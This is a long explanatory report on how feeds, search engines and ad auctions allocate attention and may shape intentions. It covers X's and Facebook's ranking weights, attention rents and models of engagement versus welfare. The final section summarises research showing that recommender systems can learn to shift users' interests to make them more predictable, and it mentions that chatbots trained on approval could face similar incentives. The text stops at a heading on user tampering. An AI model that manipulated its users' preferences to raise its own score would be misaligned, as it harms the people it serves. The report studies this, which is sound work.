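# How algorithms that allocate attention may shape human intentions, and what could limit them

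## What attention is and how it can lead to intention

A ranking system is software that selects items from a large collection and orders them for a particular person. Social media feeds, search engines and advertising systems all do this, and AI assistants do something similar when they choose a few facts or products to include in an answer. A person can look at only a few of the available items, so the order largely determines which ones they see. The term "attention economy" refers to markets in which firms compete for people's attention and earn money from it, mostly through advertising.

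Researchers, regulators and companies disagree about how much this selection changes what people want, plan and do, and about what should limit it. Some of the disagreement is about words. Clicks, purchases, changed opinions and changed plans are different outcomes, but people often treat evidence of one as evidence of another.

### Why attention is scarce

The idea of attention as a scarce resource goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who set it out in a 1971 essay. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints long extracts from that essay. Simon observed that a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce, because rabbits eat lettuce and there is only so much of it. Information similarly uses up the attention of the people who receive it. Hence "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", and people need to divide their attention sensibly among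 the many sources that could take it.

Most of the cost of information therefore falls on the recipient, who has to spend time taking it in. Simon suggested that his friends work out what the *New York Times* cost them, including the hours they spent reading it. The total alarmed them, but not enough to make them cancel, and he allowed that the benefits might still outweigh the costs. Scarcity of attention means that an hour spent on one thing is unavailable for others, which is not in itself a harm.

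*Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) reproduces Simon's example of a foreign ministry whose teletype machines fell behind whenever a lot was happening in the world. The ministry replaced them with much faster printers, and apparently no one asked whether the minister and his staff could read the extra volume. Simon thought this was backwards. In a passage that *Information and Attention* quotes, he argued that an information system saves attention only if it takes in more than it puts out, and that designers should first ask how much information it will allow to be withheld. A feed or a search engine meets that test, since it withholds nearly everything. But Simon had in mind an organisation that filters for its own managers. A commercial feed filters for a reader according to an objective (the quantity the system maximises) that somebody else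 has chosen, and Simon's argument does not settle whether that person's interests agree with the reader's.

Attention is scarce in two senses. Simon counted it in hours, and the day has a fixed number of them. Psychologists usually mean the limit on what a mind can process at any one moment. *The Attention Habit II* (Anderson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines attention as the mechanism by which the brain selectively processes part of what the senses take in, so that important information gets priority at stages with limited capacity. Time, clicks and gaze are all indirect measures of attention. For example, someone may leave a feed running for an hour while half listening to the radio, and the company will record an hour of viewing time.

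According to Caulfield's summary, the political scientist Karl Deutsch, who spoke on the same panel as Simon in 1971, treated attention as a series of operations. A person recognises that something deserves notice, keeps track of it, interprets it, decides on a response, carries it out and learns from the result. Viewing time is evidence that a person is keeping track of something, but it provides little evidence of how they interpret it or what they decide to do.

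### What draws attention

A person who scans a list of contacts for a friend's name is directing her attention toward a goal. If something flashes at the edge of the screen, her attention may go there even though she had no wish to look. Psychologists call the first kind of attention goal-directed and the second stimulus-driven, and they use the term "capture" when something draws a person's attention despite her intention to focus elsewhere. Anderson and colleagues connect the distinction to two networks in the brain. A dorsal network maintains what the person is looking for, and a ventral network works as a "circuit breaker" that interrupts the search when something unexpected or conspicuous appears. These interruptions can be useful because a person who could never be distracted would miss things she needed to know.

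Past experience also influences attention, an effect known as "selection history". In one experiment that Anderson and colleagues describe, objects that had earlier earned participants a reward kept capturing their attention, even though the objects were inconspicuous, participants knew they were irrelevant to the task, and the rewards had stopped. Munneke, Belopolsky and Theeuwes (2016), in *Distractors associated with reward break through the focus of attention*, told participants where the target would appear and found that rare distractors signalling a reward still drew attention away, while participants ignored distractors that signalled none. Reward also affects deliberate searches. When participants could look for either of two coloured targets, they tended to favour the colour that had earlier been rewarded, even when the other was quicker to find.

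These experiments used simple displays of coloured shapes and measured only attention, not what followed it. The results may well also apply to notification badges, which have often led to a message from a friend and so might come to attract attention themselves. *Terms of debate* (Liesefeld, Lamy and colleagues, 2024), a glossary by 21 specialists in visual distraction, notes that its definitions fit poorly when someone is looking for a friend's car keys in an untidy house, where it is unclear what counts as the display.

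Vision researchers use "salience" to mean something's physical contrast with its surroundings. Researchers who study judgement use it to mean how readily something comes to mind or stands out when a person judges or chooses, which is the sense that bears on intention.

### What an intention is

Most philosophers now start from Michael Bratman's account of intention. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) rejects the view that an intention is just a combination of desires and beliefs. He argues that people are planning creatures who settle in advance on what they will do so that they can coordinate their activities over time and with one another. A person's intentions must therefore be achievable together, given what the person believes, though desires need not be. For example, Bratman can rationally want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper today, even if he knows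 he cannot do both. It would be irrational for him to intend both, because no plan that includes both could succeed given what he believes.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman's later work describes intentions as attitudes that control conduct, that people tend to keep without reconsidering, and that feed into further reasoning about means. Suppose a woman intends to visit her sister on Saturday. She has settled whether to go, so she looks up trains and turns down an invitation to lunch that day. If she merely wanted to visit, she would have no particular reason to do either.

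Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, argues that people have reason to hold to a plan in this way, even though circumstances may change, because they have limited resources and a great need for coordination. They cannot decide everything afresh. Yaffe (2022), in *What is an intention?*, similarly holds that the norms governing intention spare people the effort of reconsidering practical questions they have already answered. An intention is therefore, among other things, a way of saving attention, which Simon said was scarce.

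Some critics of Bratman's account still hope to reduce intention to desire and belief, others think that intending to do something is partly believing that one will do it, and a few regard the supposed demand for consistency as a myth. These disputes matter little here because this report uses only the distinction between being drawn to an option and having settled on it.

That difference separates intentions from attitudes and preferences. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of something, and a person can think well of cycling for years without planning to cycle. A preference ranks options. Bratman notes that people sometimes settle on one of several options they find equally attractive, so a person can form or change an intention without any change in preference. An advertisement that tips such a choice influences what someone will do without changing what she likes.

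Ouellette and Wood (1998), in *Habit and Intention in Everyday Life*, argue that people repeat well-practised actions in constant surroundings because the processes that start and control those actions have become automatic. Conscious decisions matter more when an action is unfamiliar or the setting is unstable. Wood, Tam and Guerrero Witt (2005), in *Changing circumstances, disrupting habits*, found that a change of circumstances could break a habit and, in some cases, let people's current intentions guide the behaviour again. So someone who opens the same app on the same bus every morning may do so without any intention, and may stop without having changed her mind.

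### From exposure to action

A ranking system could affect what a person does through an influence chain: exposure, attention, belief or salience, intention, and action. For example, Maya opens a photo-sharing app on Tuesday evening to ask a friend what time to come to dinner.

Before she reaches her messages, the feed exposes her to a short video about a folding bicycle. The movement catches her attention, and she watches for forty seconds instead of scrolling past. She forms a new belief from the video, that such a bicycle would fit under her desk at work. The next morning, on a crowded bus, she thinks of the bicycle again, so it has become salient. On Thursday she forms an intention to buy one after payday. The intention has the effects Bratman describes: she measures the hallway, compares prices and turns down a weekend away that would cost too much. She may or may not buy the bicycle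 at the end of the month.

Different links in the chain require different measurements. The company's servers record the exposure and the forty seconds, and a shop records the sale. Neither record shows what Maya believed and intended in between, so a researcher would have to ask her or watch her plan. A study that compares advertisements shown with purchases made therefore cannot distinguish a considered plan from an impulse. The system may also have shown Maya the video because people like her tend to buy bicycles anyway. To find out whether the video made a difference, a researcher has to compare her with similar people who did not see it, ideally people who missed it only by chance.

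Influence can also run the other way, from intention to attention. Maya's goal of writing to her friend directed her attention in the first place. A habit can also lead a person from exposure to action with no intention in between.

### Where the chain leaks

Most items on a screen get no attention, most of what people notice doesn't change their plans, and some intentions never lead to action. Psychologists have measured this last step fairly carefully.

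Early evidence showed a strong correlation between people's intentions and their later behaviour. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) reports an average correlation of 0.53 across 422 studies, which accounts for 28% of the variation in behaviour (McDermott, 2016). But this correlation does not show that the intentions caused the behaviour. People who already exercise, for example, tend to intend to exercise, and they would probably have continued regardless of the intention they reported.

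Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran therefore looked only at experiments. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) covers 47 tests in which researchers randomly assigned people to a treatment or control condition, the treatment significantly strengthened the relevant intention, and the researchers then compared the two groups' behaviour. Measured in standard deviations (s.d.), which allow comparison of effects across different scales, intentions differed by an average of 0.66 s.d., a medium-to-large change, and behaviour by 0.36 s.d., a small-to-medium one. Prestwich (2015) concludes that intentions do influence behaviour, but that people's intentional control over their behaviour is more limited than the correlations had suggested.

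Behaviour moved a little over half as far as intention. One should not treat this ratio as fixed. Webb and Sheeran included only experiments that had changed intentions, so their figures don't measure how hard intentions are to change. Some treatments may also have affected behaviour in other ways, in which case the change in intention accounts for less than the full 0.36 effect. The work appeared in March 2006, before algorithmic feeds were widespread, so applying it to them is an extrapolation.

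The shortfall comes mainly from people who intend to act but don't, whom psychologists call "inclined abstainers". Sheeran and Webb give several reasons for this. Some people forget. In one experiment, 8% of young, healthy participants failed to carry out an intended action after a delay of only five seconds, and the figure rose to 24% when something else divided their attention. Others miss the moment to act, have second thoughts when it arrives, or spend the time on a competing activity. Conner and Norman (2022) find that strong intentions are more stable, harder to change and better predictors of behaviour than weak ones. Intentions based on a forty-second video are presumably often weak.

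The losses compound along the chain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one case in ten gets through each of the four links from exposure to action. Then one exposure in 10,000 ends in a purchase. Any single video has almost no influence on Maya, but if the company shows it to 50 million people, it still produces 5,000 sales. An effect can be negligible for nearly everyone exposed to it and still be well worth paying for. People often confuse the effect on one person with the total effect when they make claims about the power of feeds.

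### Three routes from attention to intention

Attention could alter what a person intends in at least three ways. One is by changing what she considers. Maya could not plan to buy a folding bicycle until the possibility occurred to her. Changing what she considers doesn't require persuading or misleading her, since a true and useful piece of information is enough.

Attention can also change how much weight a consideration gets. Imagine that Maya already knew about the bicycle and was choosing between it and a bus pass. A week of videos about traffic jams might make travelling time loom larger in the choice and the price loom smaller, although her options and most of her beliefs stayed the same. Experiments on gaze and on the order of options test both of these routes more directly than research on intentions does. Simon passed on an old defence against the second, a rule his father had taught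 him: "Never sign in the presence of a salesman." The rule puts a delay between the moment when something is vivid and the moment of commitment, so that other considerations have time to come back. (Whether someone who steers Maya's attention in this way wrongs her is a further question, on which theories of manipulation differ.)

The remaining route is displacement, in which something else takes the place of a plan the person already had. Maya opened the app to write to her friend. If she closes it without writing, she either forgot the plan when she needed it or put it off until it was too late. She has not changed her mind about dinner, and no one has persuaded her of anything. In the five-second experiment, divided attention tripled the rate of forgetting, and distraction is among the most common reasons people abandon what they set out to do. Displacement is hard to see in a company's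 own data. Records of engagement, such as clicks, replies and viewing time, include the video Maya watched but not the message she meant to send, so a researcher who wants to detect the loss has to find out beforehand what she came to do.

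## How ranking systems decide what people see

The forty seconds Maya spent on the bicycle video also affect what the app shows her next. The company trains a model on billions of such records to predict how each person will react to items they have not yet seen, and these predictions largely determine the order in which items appear. Most large feeds work roughly this way. X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code for its "For You" feed, so outsiders can follow its steps in unusual detail.

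### From millions of posts to a few dozen

When a user opens the feed, the system looks up which accounts she follows and what she has recently liked, replied to and shared. It then gathers posts it might show her. The documentation that X (2026) provides with its code describes two main sources. A component called Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts she follows, and another called Phoenix searches posts from everyone else. Running a large model on millions of posts at every refresh would take too much computation, so Phoenix first narrows them down. One neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, a second does the same for each post, and the system retrieves the posts whose numbers best match hers. If this search misses a post, she will not see it, even if she would have liked it.

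The search yields a few thousand posts, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk-through of the August 2026 code. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts she has already seen, and posts that contain words or come from accounts she has muted. A larger model then makes predictions about each remaining post (about sixty in the August code), including how likely she is to like it, reply, follow the author or report it, and how many seconds she will look at it.

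X's engineers write that they have "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature", so nobody wrote a rule that people like Maya enjoy bicycles. The model learned such patterns from past behaviour. People at the company still decide how much each predicted reaction counts, and a formula uses those weights to combine the predictions into a single score.

The code then multiplies the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75. It also reduces the scores of repeated posts by one author, so that the second keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps about 44%, and no post keeps less than 25%. It can lift one post by a little-known author to around fifteenth place, and it spaces out similar posts. The system then selects the top 50, runs safety checks on them and shows 35. Antipov (2026) points out in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that some safety labels hide a post from strangers but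 not from the author's followers. An author may therefore keep hearing from regular readers but stop reaching new ones.

Finally, the servers log what the person saw and how she reacted. Her recent reactions affect the next search for candidates almost at once. Engineers also use the logs to retrain the model, which changes its predictions for other people too. But the logs show only how people reacted to posts that the system chose to display. A post that nobody saw has no reactions to learn from, and lifting a few posts by unknown authors helps to fill that gap. (Whether this loop gradually changes what people want is a separate question, which researchers have mostly studied with mathematical models.)

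### How the weights set the order

The formula in X's documentation is a weighted sum:

score = sum over all reactions of (weight × predicted probability of that reaction)

Suppose the system is ranking two posts for a reader. It predicts a 5% chance that she will like post A and a 3% chance that she will reply to it. For post B, it predicts a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply. If a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10, A scores 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35 and B scores 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15, so A comes first. If both weights are 1, A scores 0.08 and B scores 0.105, so B comes first.

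The predictions are the same in both cases, and only the weights differ. With these numbers, the order flips when a reply counts exactly twice as much as a like. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number would not change the order, because only their ratios matter. The choice of weights therefore affects which authors get readers' attention. Raising the weight on replies shifts attention from authors whose posts people quietly enjoy to authors who start conversations or arguments.

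The formula also gives a furious reply the same weight as a grateful one unless the company builds a separate prediction for each. The score draws on dozens of predicted reactions, but it doesn't include whether the reader did what she opened the app to do.

### Facebook's change of weights in 2018

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would prioritize "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. In September 2021 Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of the *Wall Street Journal* used internal documents to describe the points system behind the change. A like earned 1 point, a reshare without added text earned 5, and a significant comment earned 30. Multipliers adjusted the points according to the relationship between the two people. If every reply in the example above counted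 as a significant comment, A would score 0.95 and B 0.25.

According to the same documents, one Polish political party's social media team estimated that the new weights had led it to shift from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative ones. This is the team's own account of its motives, and a party might have reasons to blame Facebook for its tone, but it suggests that weights can alter what people write as well as which posts others see.

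Facebook also had trouble with the weight it gave emoji reactions. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in the *Washington Post* in October 2021 that, starting in 2017, the company counted each one, including the angry face, as five likes. In 2019 its data scientists found that posts drawing many angry faces were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. The company lowered the angry face's weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Its researchers then found that users saw less misinformation but were about as active as before. In this case at least, a weight that promoted worse material seems to have added little activity.

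### X's weights from 2023 to 2026

Twitter first released ranking code in March 2023. Messing, in *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, found it authentic but heavily redacted, and doubted that anyone could learn much from it. The company documented some engagement weights in a separate repository. *Engagement Weight Calculator*, an analysis of that release, lists 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the post's author engages with, and warns that the live system may have used other values.

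The company released new code in January 2026, and Elon Musk promised an update every four weeks, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) recounts. Leibniz HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* questioned whether this would clarify much, partly because the role of the company's Grok model in ranking posts remained unclear. On 13 August X went considerably further and published its working weights, along with the code it uses to train the model. Antipov lists the main ones:

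| Predicted reaction | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote, or send by direct message | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

X's ranking formula multiplies each weight by the probability that a particular viewer will react in a certain way, such as by liking or reporting a post. It does not count the likes or reports the post has already received. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so a small weight on them would have almost no effect. Many readers instead divided the weight on reports, 234, by the weight on likes, 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added an explanation to the code the next day.

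The negative weights can still decide the order. With August's weights for likes and replies, post A scores 0.175 and post B scores 0.075. If the model also predicted a 0.25% chance that the reader would mark A "not interested", and no such chance for B, A would lose 0.108 and rank below B.

In July 2026, X began boosting posts by "mutuals", people who follow each other (Hutchinson, 2026, *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*). *A Like Is Worth 0.5* traces the change through the code, where the reply weight for an original post by a mutual rises from 5 to 20. If post A came from a mutual, its score would rise from 0.175 to 0.625. A mutual's post with a predicted chance of a reply near zero would gain almost nothing.

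The change was meant to reduce "ragebait", posts designed to make people angry. Nikita Bier, formerly X's head of product, wrote in August that predicted replies had been its largest cause, because the system counted angry replies like any others and so showed more of it. He was responding to a study of X's feed, and Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) quotes him as saying that the boost for friends had since cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. He called the boost 15-fold, but the published code adds 15 to a weight of 5, which makes it fourfold. Engadget's reporter saw no such improvement in their own feed, though neither that impression nor Bier's post is a good measure of what millions of people see.

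X has kept adjusting the weights. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, commentator Mick's reading of the early December 2026 release, gives weights of −55.72 for "not interested" and 0.708 for a like. Mick describes the "not interested" weight as a growing penalty, and it has grown relative to weights that stayed the same, such as the 20 for copying a link. But it has shrunk relative to the weight for a like, from about 86 times as large in August to about 79 times in December.

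The same release makes the feed check for labels that mark a post as fishing for replies, shares or clicks. X says a post with such a label gets no credit for those reactions. Mick thinks this rule is already in force but could not confirm it, because the public code doesn't include the final switch.

An outsider could not reconstruct someone's feed even with a complete set of weights, because the probabilities come from a model trained on private records of behaviour. X gives outsiders only synthetic data and reduced versions to experiment with. The code shows what the system rewards, but researchers have to audit real feeds or run experiments on them to learn what it promotes in practice.

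### How advertisers buy positions

Advertisers pay for their places, usually through an auction that takes a fraction of a second while the page loads. Each advertiser has already set a bid, the amount it would pay for a click. The system multiplies each bid by the predicted probability that this person will click, which gives the amount the platform can expect to earn by showing the advertisement once.

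Suppose a car maker bids $2 per click and the system predicts a 1% chance that Maya will click. A bicycle shop bids $1, with a predicted chance of 3%. The car maker's advertisement is worth 2 cents per showing and the shop's is worth 3 cents, so the shop wins with half the bid. In the common "second-price" design, the shop pays only what it needs to stay ahead, which here is about 67 cents per click. When several positions are for sale, each winner pays just enough to beat the advertiser below. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2007) shows that, with more than one position, an advertiser can sometimes do better by bidding less than a click is worth to it.

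The formula varies by company. Meta, which owns Facebook, adds a term for the advertisement's quality and lets advertisers bid for later steps, such as a purchase. The system then tries to show the advertisement to people likely to buy, some of whom would have bought without it.

Advertising can also affect the order of unpaid posts. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X's default code places advertisements only beside posts it classes as safe for brands, and it may rearrange the ranked posts to do this.

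### Attention rents

A company that sells positions in its rankings has a reason to put paid items where better unpaid ones would have gone. O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato (2024) build a theory of market power on this in *Algorithmic attention rents*. In economics, "rent" is profit above the normal competitive rate that comes from controlling something scarce. They argue that on a large platform, the scarce thing is users' attention.

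They argue that a platform first attracts users by giving them very good results, and suppliers and advertisers come because the users are there. More users bring more data, which improves the results and makes it harder for rivals to catch up. In their account, once growth slows, the platform can let the results get somewhat worse without losing many users. Users pay no money, so the harm to them is wasted attention. The platform makes money from that attention by charging advertisers for it, or by making suppliers pay for visibility they used to earn through relevance.

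O'Reilly and colleagues accept that some high profits and advertising are legitimate, since a firm that invents something useful may earn unusually large profits for years and a free service has to cover its costs. Attention becomes a rent when the platform takes more than it needs for a normal return on capital. They prefer this account to Shoshana Zuboff's theory of "surveillance capitalism", in which the abuse is taking personal data to manipulate behaviour. They see data mostly as a means of allocating attention, and think people often welcome personalisation. They want regulators to make platforms disclose the internal measures they use to allocate attention, because declining quality cannot be detected from a price of zero.

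Detecting a rent requires knowing what the platform would have shown otherwise. For this comparison, O'Reilly and colleagues use the "organic" results, which the platform's own algorithm ranks highest before any self-serving distortion. This works fairly well for a search engine or a shop, where an observer can see that the most relevant kettle sits below four sponsored ones. It works less well for a social media feed, whose organic order may already favour whatever keeps people scrolling and so seeing advertisements. If ranking for engagement counts as a self-serving distortion, there is no undistorted list to compare with, and if it doesn't, an observer would find no rent of this kind in a feed without advertisements, however much of its users' time it wasted.

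### Measuring who directs attention

*Push and Pull* (Wojtowicz, Jain and Vincent, 2024) offers a way to quantify this conflict. It defines "attentional agency" as the ability to allocate one's attention according to one's own desires, goals and intentions. Its model has an agent, who wants to see things she values; an advocate, such as an advertiser or influencer, who wants her to see something specific; and a platform, which decides the order in which content is shown to her.

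Each item has one value for the agent and another for the advocate. Items lower on the screen count for less because people pay them less attention. The platform chooses the order that maximises λ × (the agent's total value) + (1 − λ) × (the advocate's total value), using its best estimates of both. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the platform serves only the agent, and at 0 only the advocate. Two ratios then describe the result:

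- Pull is the value the agent gets, divided by the most the platform could have given her.
- Push is the value the advocate gets, divided by the most the platform could have given it.

Imagine that Maya's screen has room for two items and that the second gets half as much attention as the first. A friend's post is worth 10 to her and nothing to an advertiser. A video is worth 6 to her and 2 to the advertiser, and an advertisement is worth 2 to her and 12 to the advertiser. Her best screen shows the friend's post and then the video, for a total of 10 + 3 = 13. The advertiser's best screen, the advertisement and then the video, happens to be worth 13 to it as well. The platform's choice of λ determines what she sees:

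| λ | First item | Second item | Pull | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Advertisement | Friend's post | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 0.7 | Friend's post | Advertisement | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| 0.8 | Friend's post | Video | 1.00 | 0.08 |

The more the two sides' wishes conflict, the steeper the trade-off. Both measures could reach 1 if Maya and the advertiser valued the same things, or if each cared only about matters to which the other was indifferent. If they wanted exactly opposite things, the platform could serve only one of them. Wojtowicz and colleagues add that better predictions do not necessarily favour the user. With a more accurate model of Maya, the platform can find posts she will value, but it can also find the advertisement most likely to influence her.

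The paper proposes that platforms publish the distribution of pull and push across groups of users, offer a paid version without push, and provide a neutral option such as a chronological feed. The neutral option might well lower pull, since the newest posts are not always what a person most wants. The paper is theoretical and does not measure any live platform, but it argues that companies already compute most of the necessary quantities.

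The measures have two weaknesses. Pull compares what the agent gets with the best the platform could do given what it knows about her, so a platform that knows very little can score a perfect 1 while showing her mediocre items. The more serious weakness is that the agent's values are inferred from her behaviour. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge this and mention compulsive use as a case where what people attend to differs from what is good for them. It also fits poorly with their definition, which refers to goals and intentions. If the system infers from Maya's past viewing that she values bicycle videos most, it can fill her screen with them and achieve perfect pull, even if she never sends the message she opened the app to write.

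## What mathematical models say about changing users' preferences

A system that learns what Maya values only from what she watches may misjudge what she wants, by treating forty seconds of viewing as a sign that she wanted to spend them that way. It may also change her preferences, so that after a few months she wants whatever the system can most easily supply. Theorists have modelled both problems. They assume how people respond to what they see, then work out what a ranking system would do and how its users would fare, so their models don't measure any link in the influence chain.

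### When engagement misreads what people want

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, consider a platform that tries to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. They compare it to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loved the crisps or hopes someone will take the bowl away.

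The user in their model has two selves. A deliberate self decides whether to open the app, based on what a visit is worth on average. An impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen, and if it likes that item, the user moves on to the next one before the deliberate self has any say. Four quantities describe a session:

- v is the average value of an item to the deliberate self.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could have done in that time.
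- q is the probability, after each item, that the deliberate self still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, which the paper calls "moreishness".

On average, the deliberate self wants 1/(1 − q) items and gains v − W from each. Once it has had enough, it has to wait until an item fails to hook the impulsive self, which takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. These extra items are worth nothing to it, and each costs W. So:

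expected engagement = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected welfare is negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero. For example, let v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so that the user wants five items per visit:

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | User's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
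| 0.9 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

A company that keeps adjusting its feed to lengthen sessions could move down this table, and each step would look like a success until the user abruptly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user with zero welfare. They connect this result to heavy users who suddenly announce that they are deleting their accounts.

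Longer sessions can also mean that the user is better off. If the company leaves p at 0 and raises q to 0.89 by finding items that hold the deliberate self's interest for longer, the user again views nine items, but her welfare is 9 instead of 1, so the company cannot distinguish these cases by session length alone.

The paper proves that the most engaging content can be worse for the user than the best available content only if it is more moreish, or if it holds her interest for longer while each item is worth less, as a long series of instructional videos might compared with one short one. If little of the content is moreish and most items have similar value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare. A company therefore has to find out which case applies to its own feed. It could survey users to see whether satisfaction keeps rising with session length. It could also track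 both how many people visit and how long they stay, since moreish content lengthens some people's sessions while driving others away.

The model assumes that items are independent draws from the same pool and that users never change. It also treats the deliberate self's preferences as the user's real ones, which is more disputable. Someone who planned to read one article and spent an hour looking at a friend's wedding photographs may decide afterwards that the plan was the mistake. (Whether people really do use feeds more than they intend is a question for experiments.)

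### Users who train their feeds

The user in this model can only stay or leave, but many people also try to teach the system what to show them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) also divides the user into an impulsive self and a deliberate self, but lets the deliberate self act strategically. The deliberate self chooses whether to engage with an item, and the impulsive self determines for how long.

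Suppose tempting videos hold Maya for 20 minutes and useful ones for 5. If she opens both kinds whenever they appear, the tempting ones produce four times as much engagement, and showing the others would only reduce it. To reverse this, she has to refuse the tempting videos more than three times in four, and she gives up some enjoyment each time. Shirali calculates how far ahead a user must look for this to be worthwhile. A user who looks less far ahead ends up behaving in the way that suits the algorithm. The required distance can be long, but a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click with no other benefit to her, can shorten it considerably because it lets her express dislike without disengaging.

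Researchers disagree about how common such behaviour is. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) predicts that most users will just pick the option they like best. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this by giving 750 people a custom music player. They told half of them to expect personalised recommendations at the end, and gave different groups different descriptions of how the algorithm learned. Participants told that it mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as much as those told that it mainly used listening time. Participants expecting recommendations also behaved differently from the others on almost every measure. In a survey afterwards, nearly half reported using similar tactics on real platforms, and some said they ignored songs they liked to avoid getting too many others like them. The experiment measured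 clicks and listening time just after researchers had explained the algorithm, so it is better evidence that people can adapt in this way than of how often they do.

Companies' data become harder to interpret if users often change their behaviour to influence what an algorithm shows them. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, model this as a repeated game in which the platform commits to an algorithm and the user then decides how to respond. When the user's and platform's interests are similar enough, strategic behaviour helps the platform by giving it information it would otherwise miss. But the data may mislead a company trying to predict what people would do under a different algorithm. A user might skip a song because she dislikes it, or because she expects that playing it would bring twenty more like it. If the company switches to a signal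 that seems harder to fake, such as viewing time, users may learn to manage that too. The paper recommends designing algorithms that give users no reason to behave strategically, for example by offering them a choice of algorithms.

People also try to change what others see. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, and 32 said they had engaged with or avoided content for this reason. In their model, a recommender captures too little of a minority's tastes, so it shows minority users what the majority likes. If enough majority users deliberately engage with a niche item, the system starts recommending it to the minority, but if they engage with it too much, the system may misclassify them as minority users. These campaigns are often protests against the platform, but they add engagement, so a platform that maximises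 engagement also gains from them.

*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who ignore some recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting. It draws on a psychological theory that people return to a baseline opinion after a temporary change. If the theory is right, consuming less recommended content should undo the drift, but if changes last, a system can benefit from causing them.

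### When it pays to change the user

Suppose a system shows a user one of two topics in each of ten rounds. Topic A holds her attention with probability 0.5 every time. Topic B starts at 0.3, but each showing raises its probability by 0.1, up to a ceiling of 0.9.

A short-sighted system compares 0.5 with 0.3 in each round and always shows A, for an expected total of 10 × 0.5 = 5.0 engagements. A far-sighted system shows B throughout, for an expected total of 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8 + (4 × 0.9) = 6.9. B's expected total is lower than A's at first and equals it after five rounds, so a system has to plan at least six rounds ahead to choose B.

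This calculation does not include whether the change is good for the user. The expected total is 6.9 engagements whether topic B is chamber music, which many people enjoy more once they know it, or conspiracy theories. A good piano teacher also puts up with some dull early lessons to build later interest, but she does it for the pupil's benefit.

### How short-sighted systems can learn to plan

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that building only short-sighted systems, the precaution the example suggests, is harder than it sounds. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a system changes the mix of people or interests that it has to predict. A recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. Chatbots trained on users' approval could face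 a similar incentive. An incentive is "hidden" if the system behaves as though it were absent.

In one of their tests, a program plays a game against its own past choices. In each round it can cooperate or defect. Defecting gains half a point immediately but loses a full point in the next round. The researchers set the program to maximise only the current round's reward, so it should defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

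The researchers then added population-based training, in which many copies of a program learn side by side. The procedure periodically replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts the new copies' settings. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, giving up points now for more points later. The reward had not changed, but the procedure favoured programs that benefited from their own earlier cooperation. Even without population-based training, a standard learning method set to ignore the future ended up mostly cooperating in three runs out of five.

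Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with several types of users. Whenever the system put an article at the top for one type of user, that type became more interested in the article's topic. Users became more or less likely to return, depending on how much the article interested them. In 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and it changed the user base faster, typically until only one type of user remained.

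Drift occurs in this simulation because the researchers built it in, but they found that switching from ordinary to population-based training can increase it. The increase appeared only once accuracy passed 60%, and below that level population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training. The researchers also tried rotating the programs among copies of the environment, so that none would benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but not on the simulated news site.

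### User tampering

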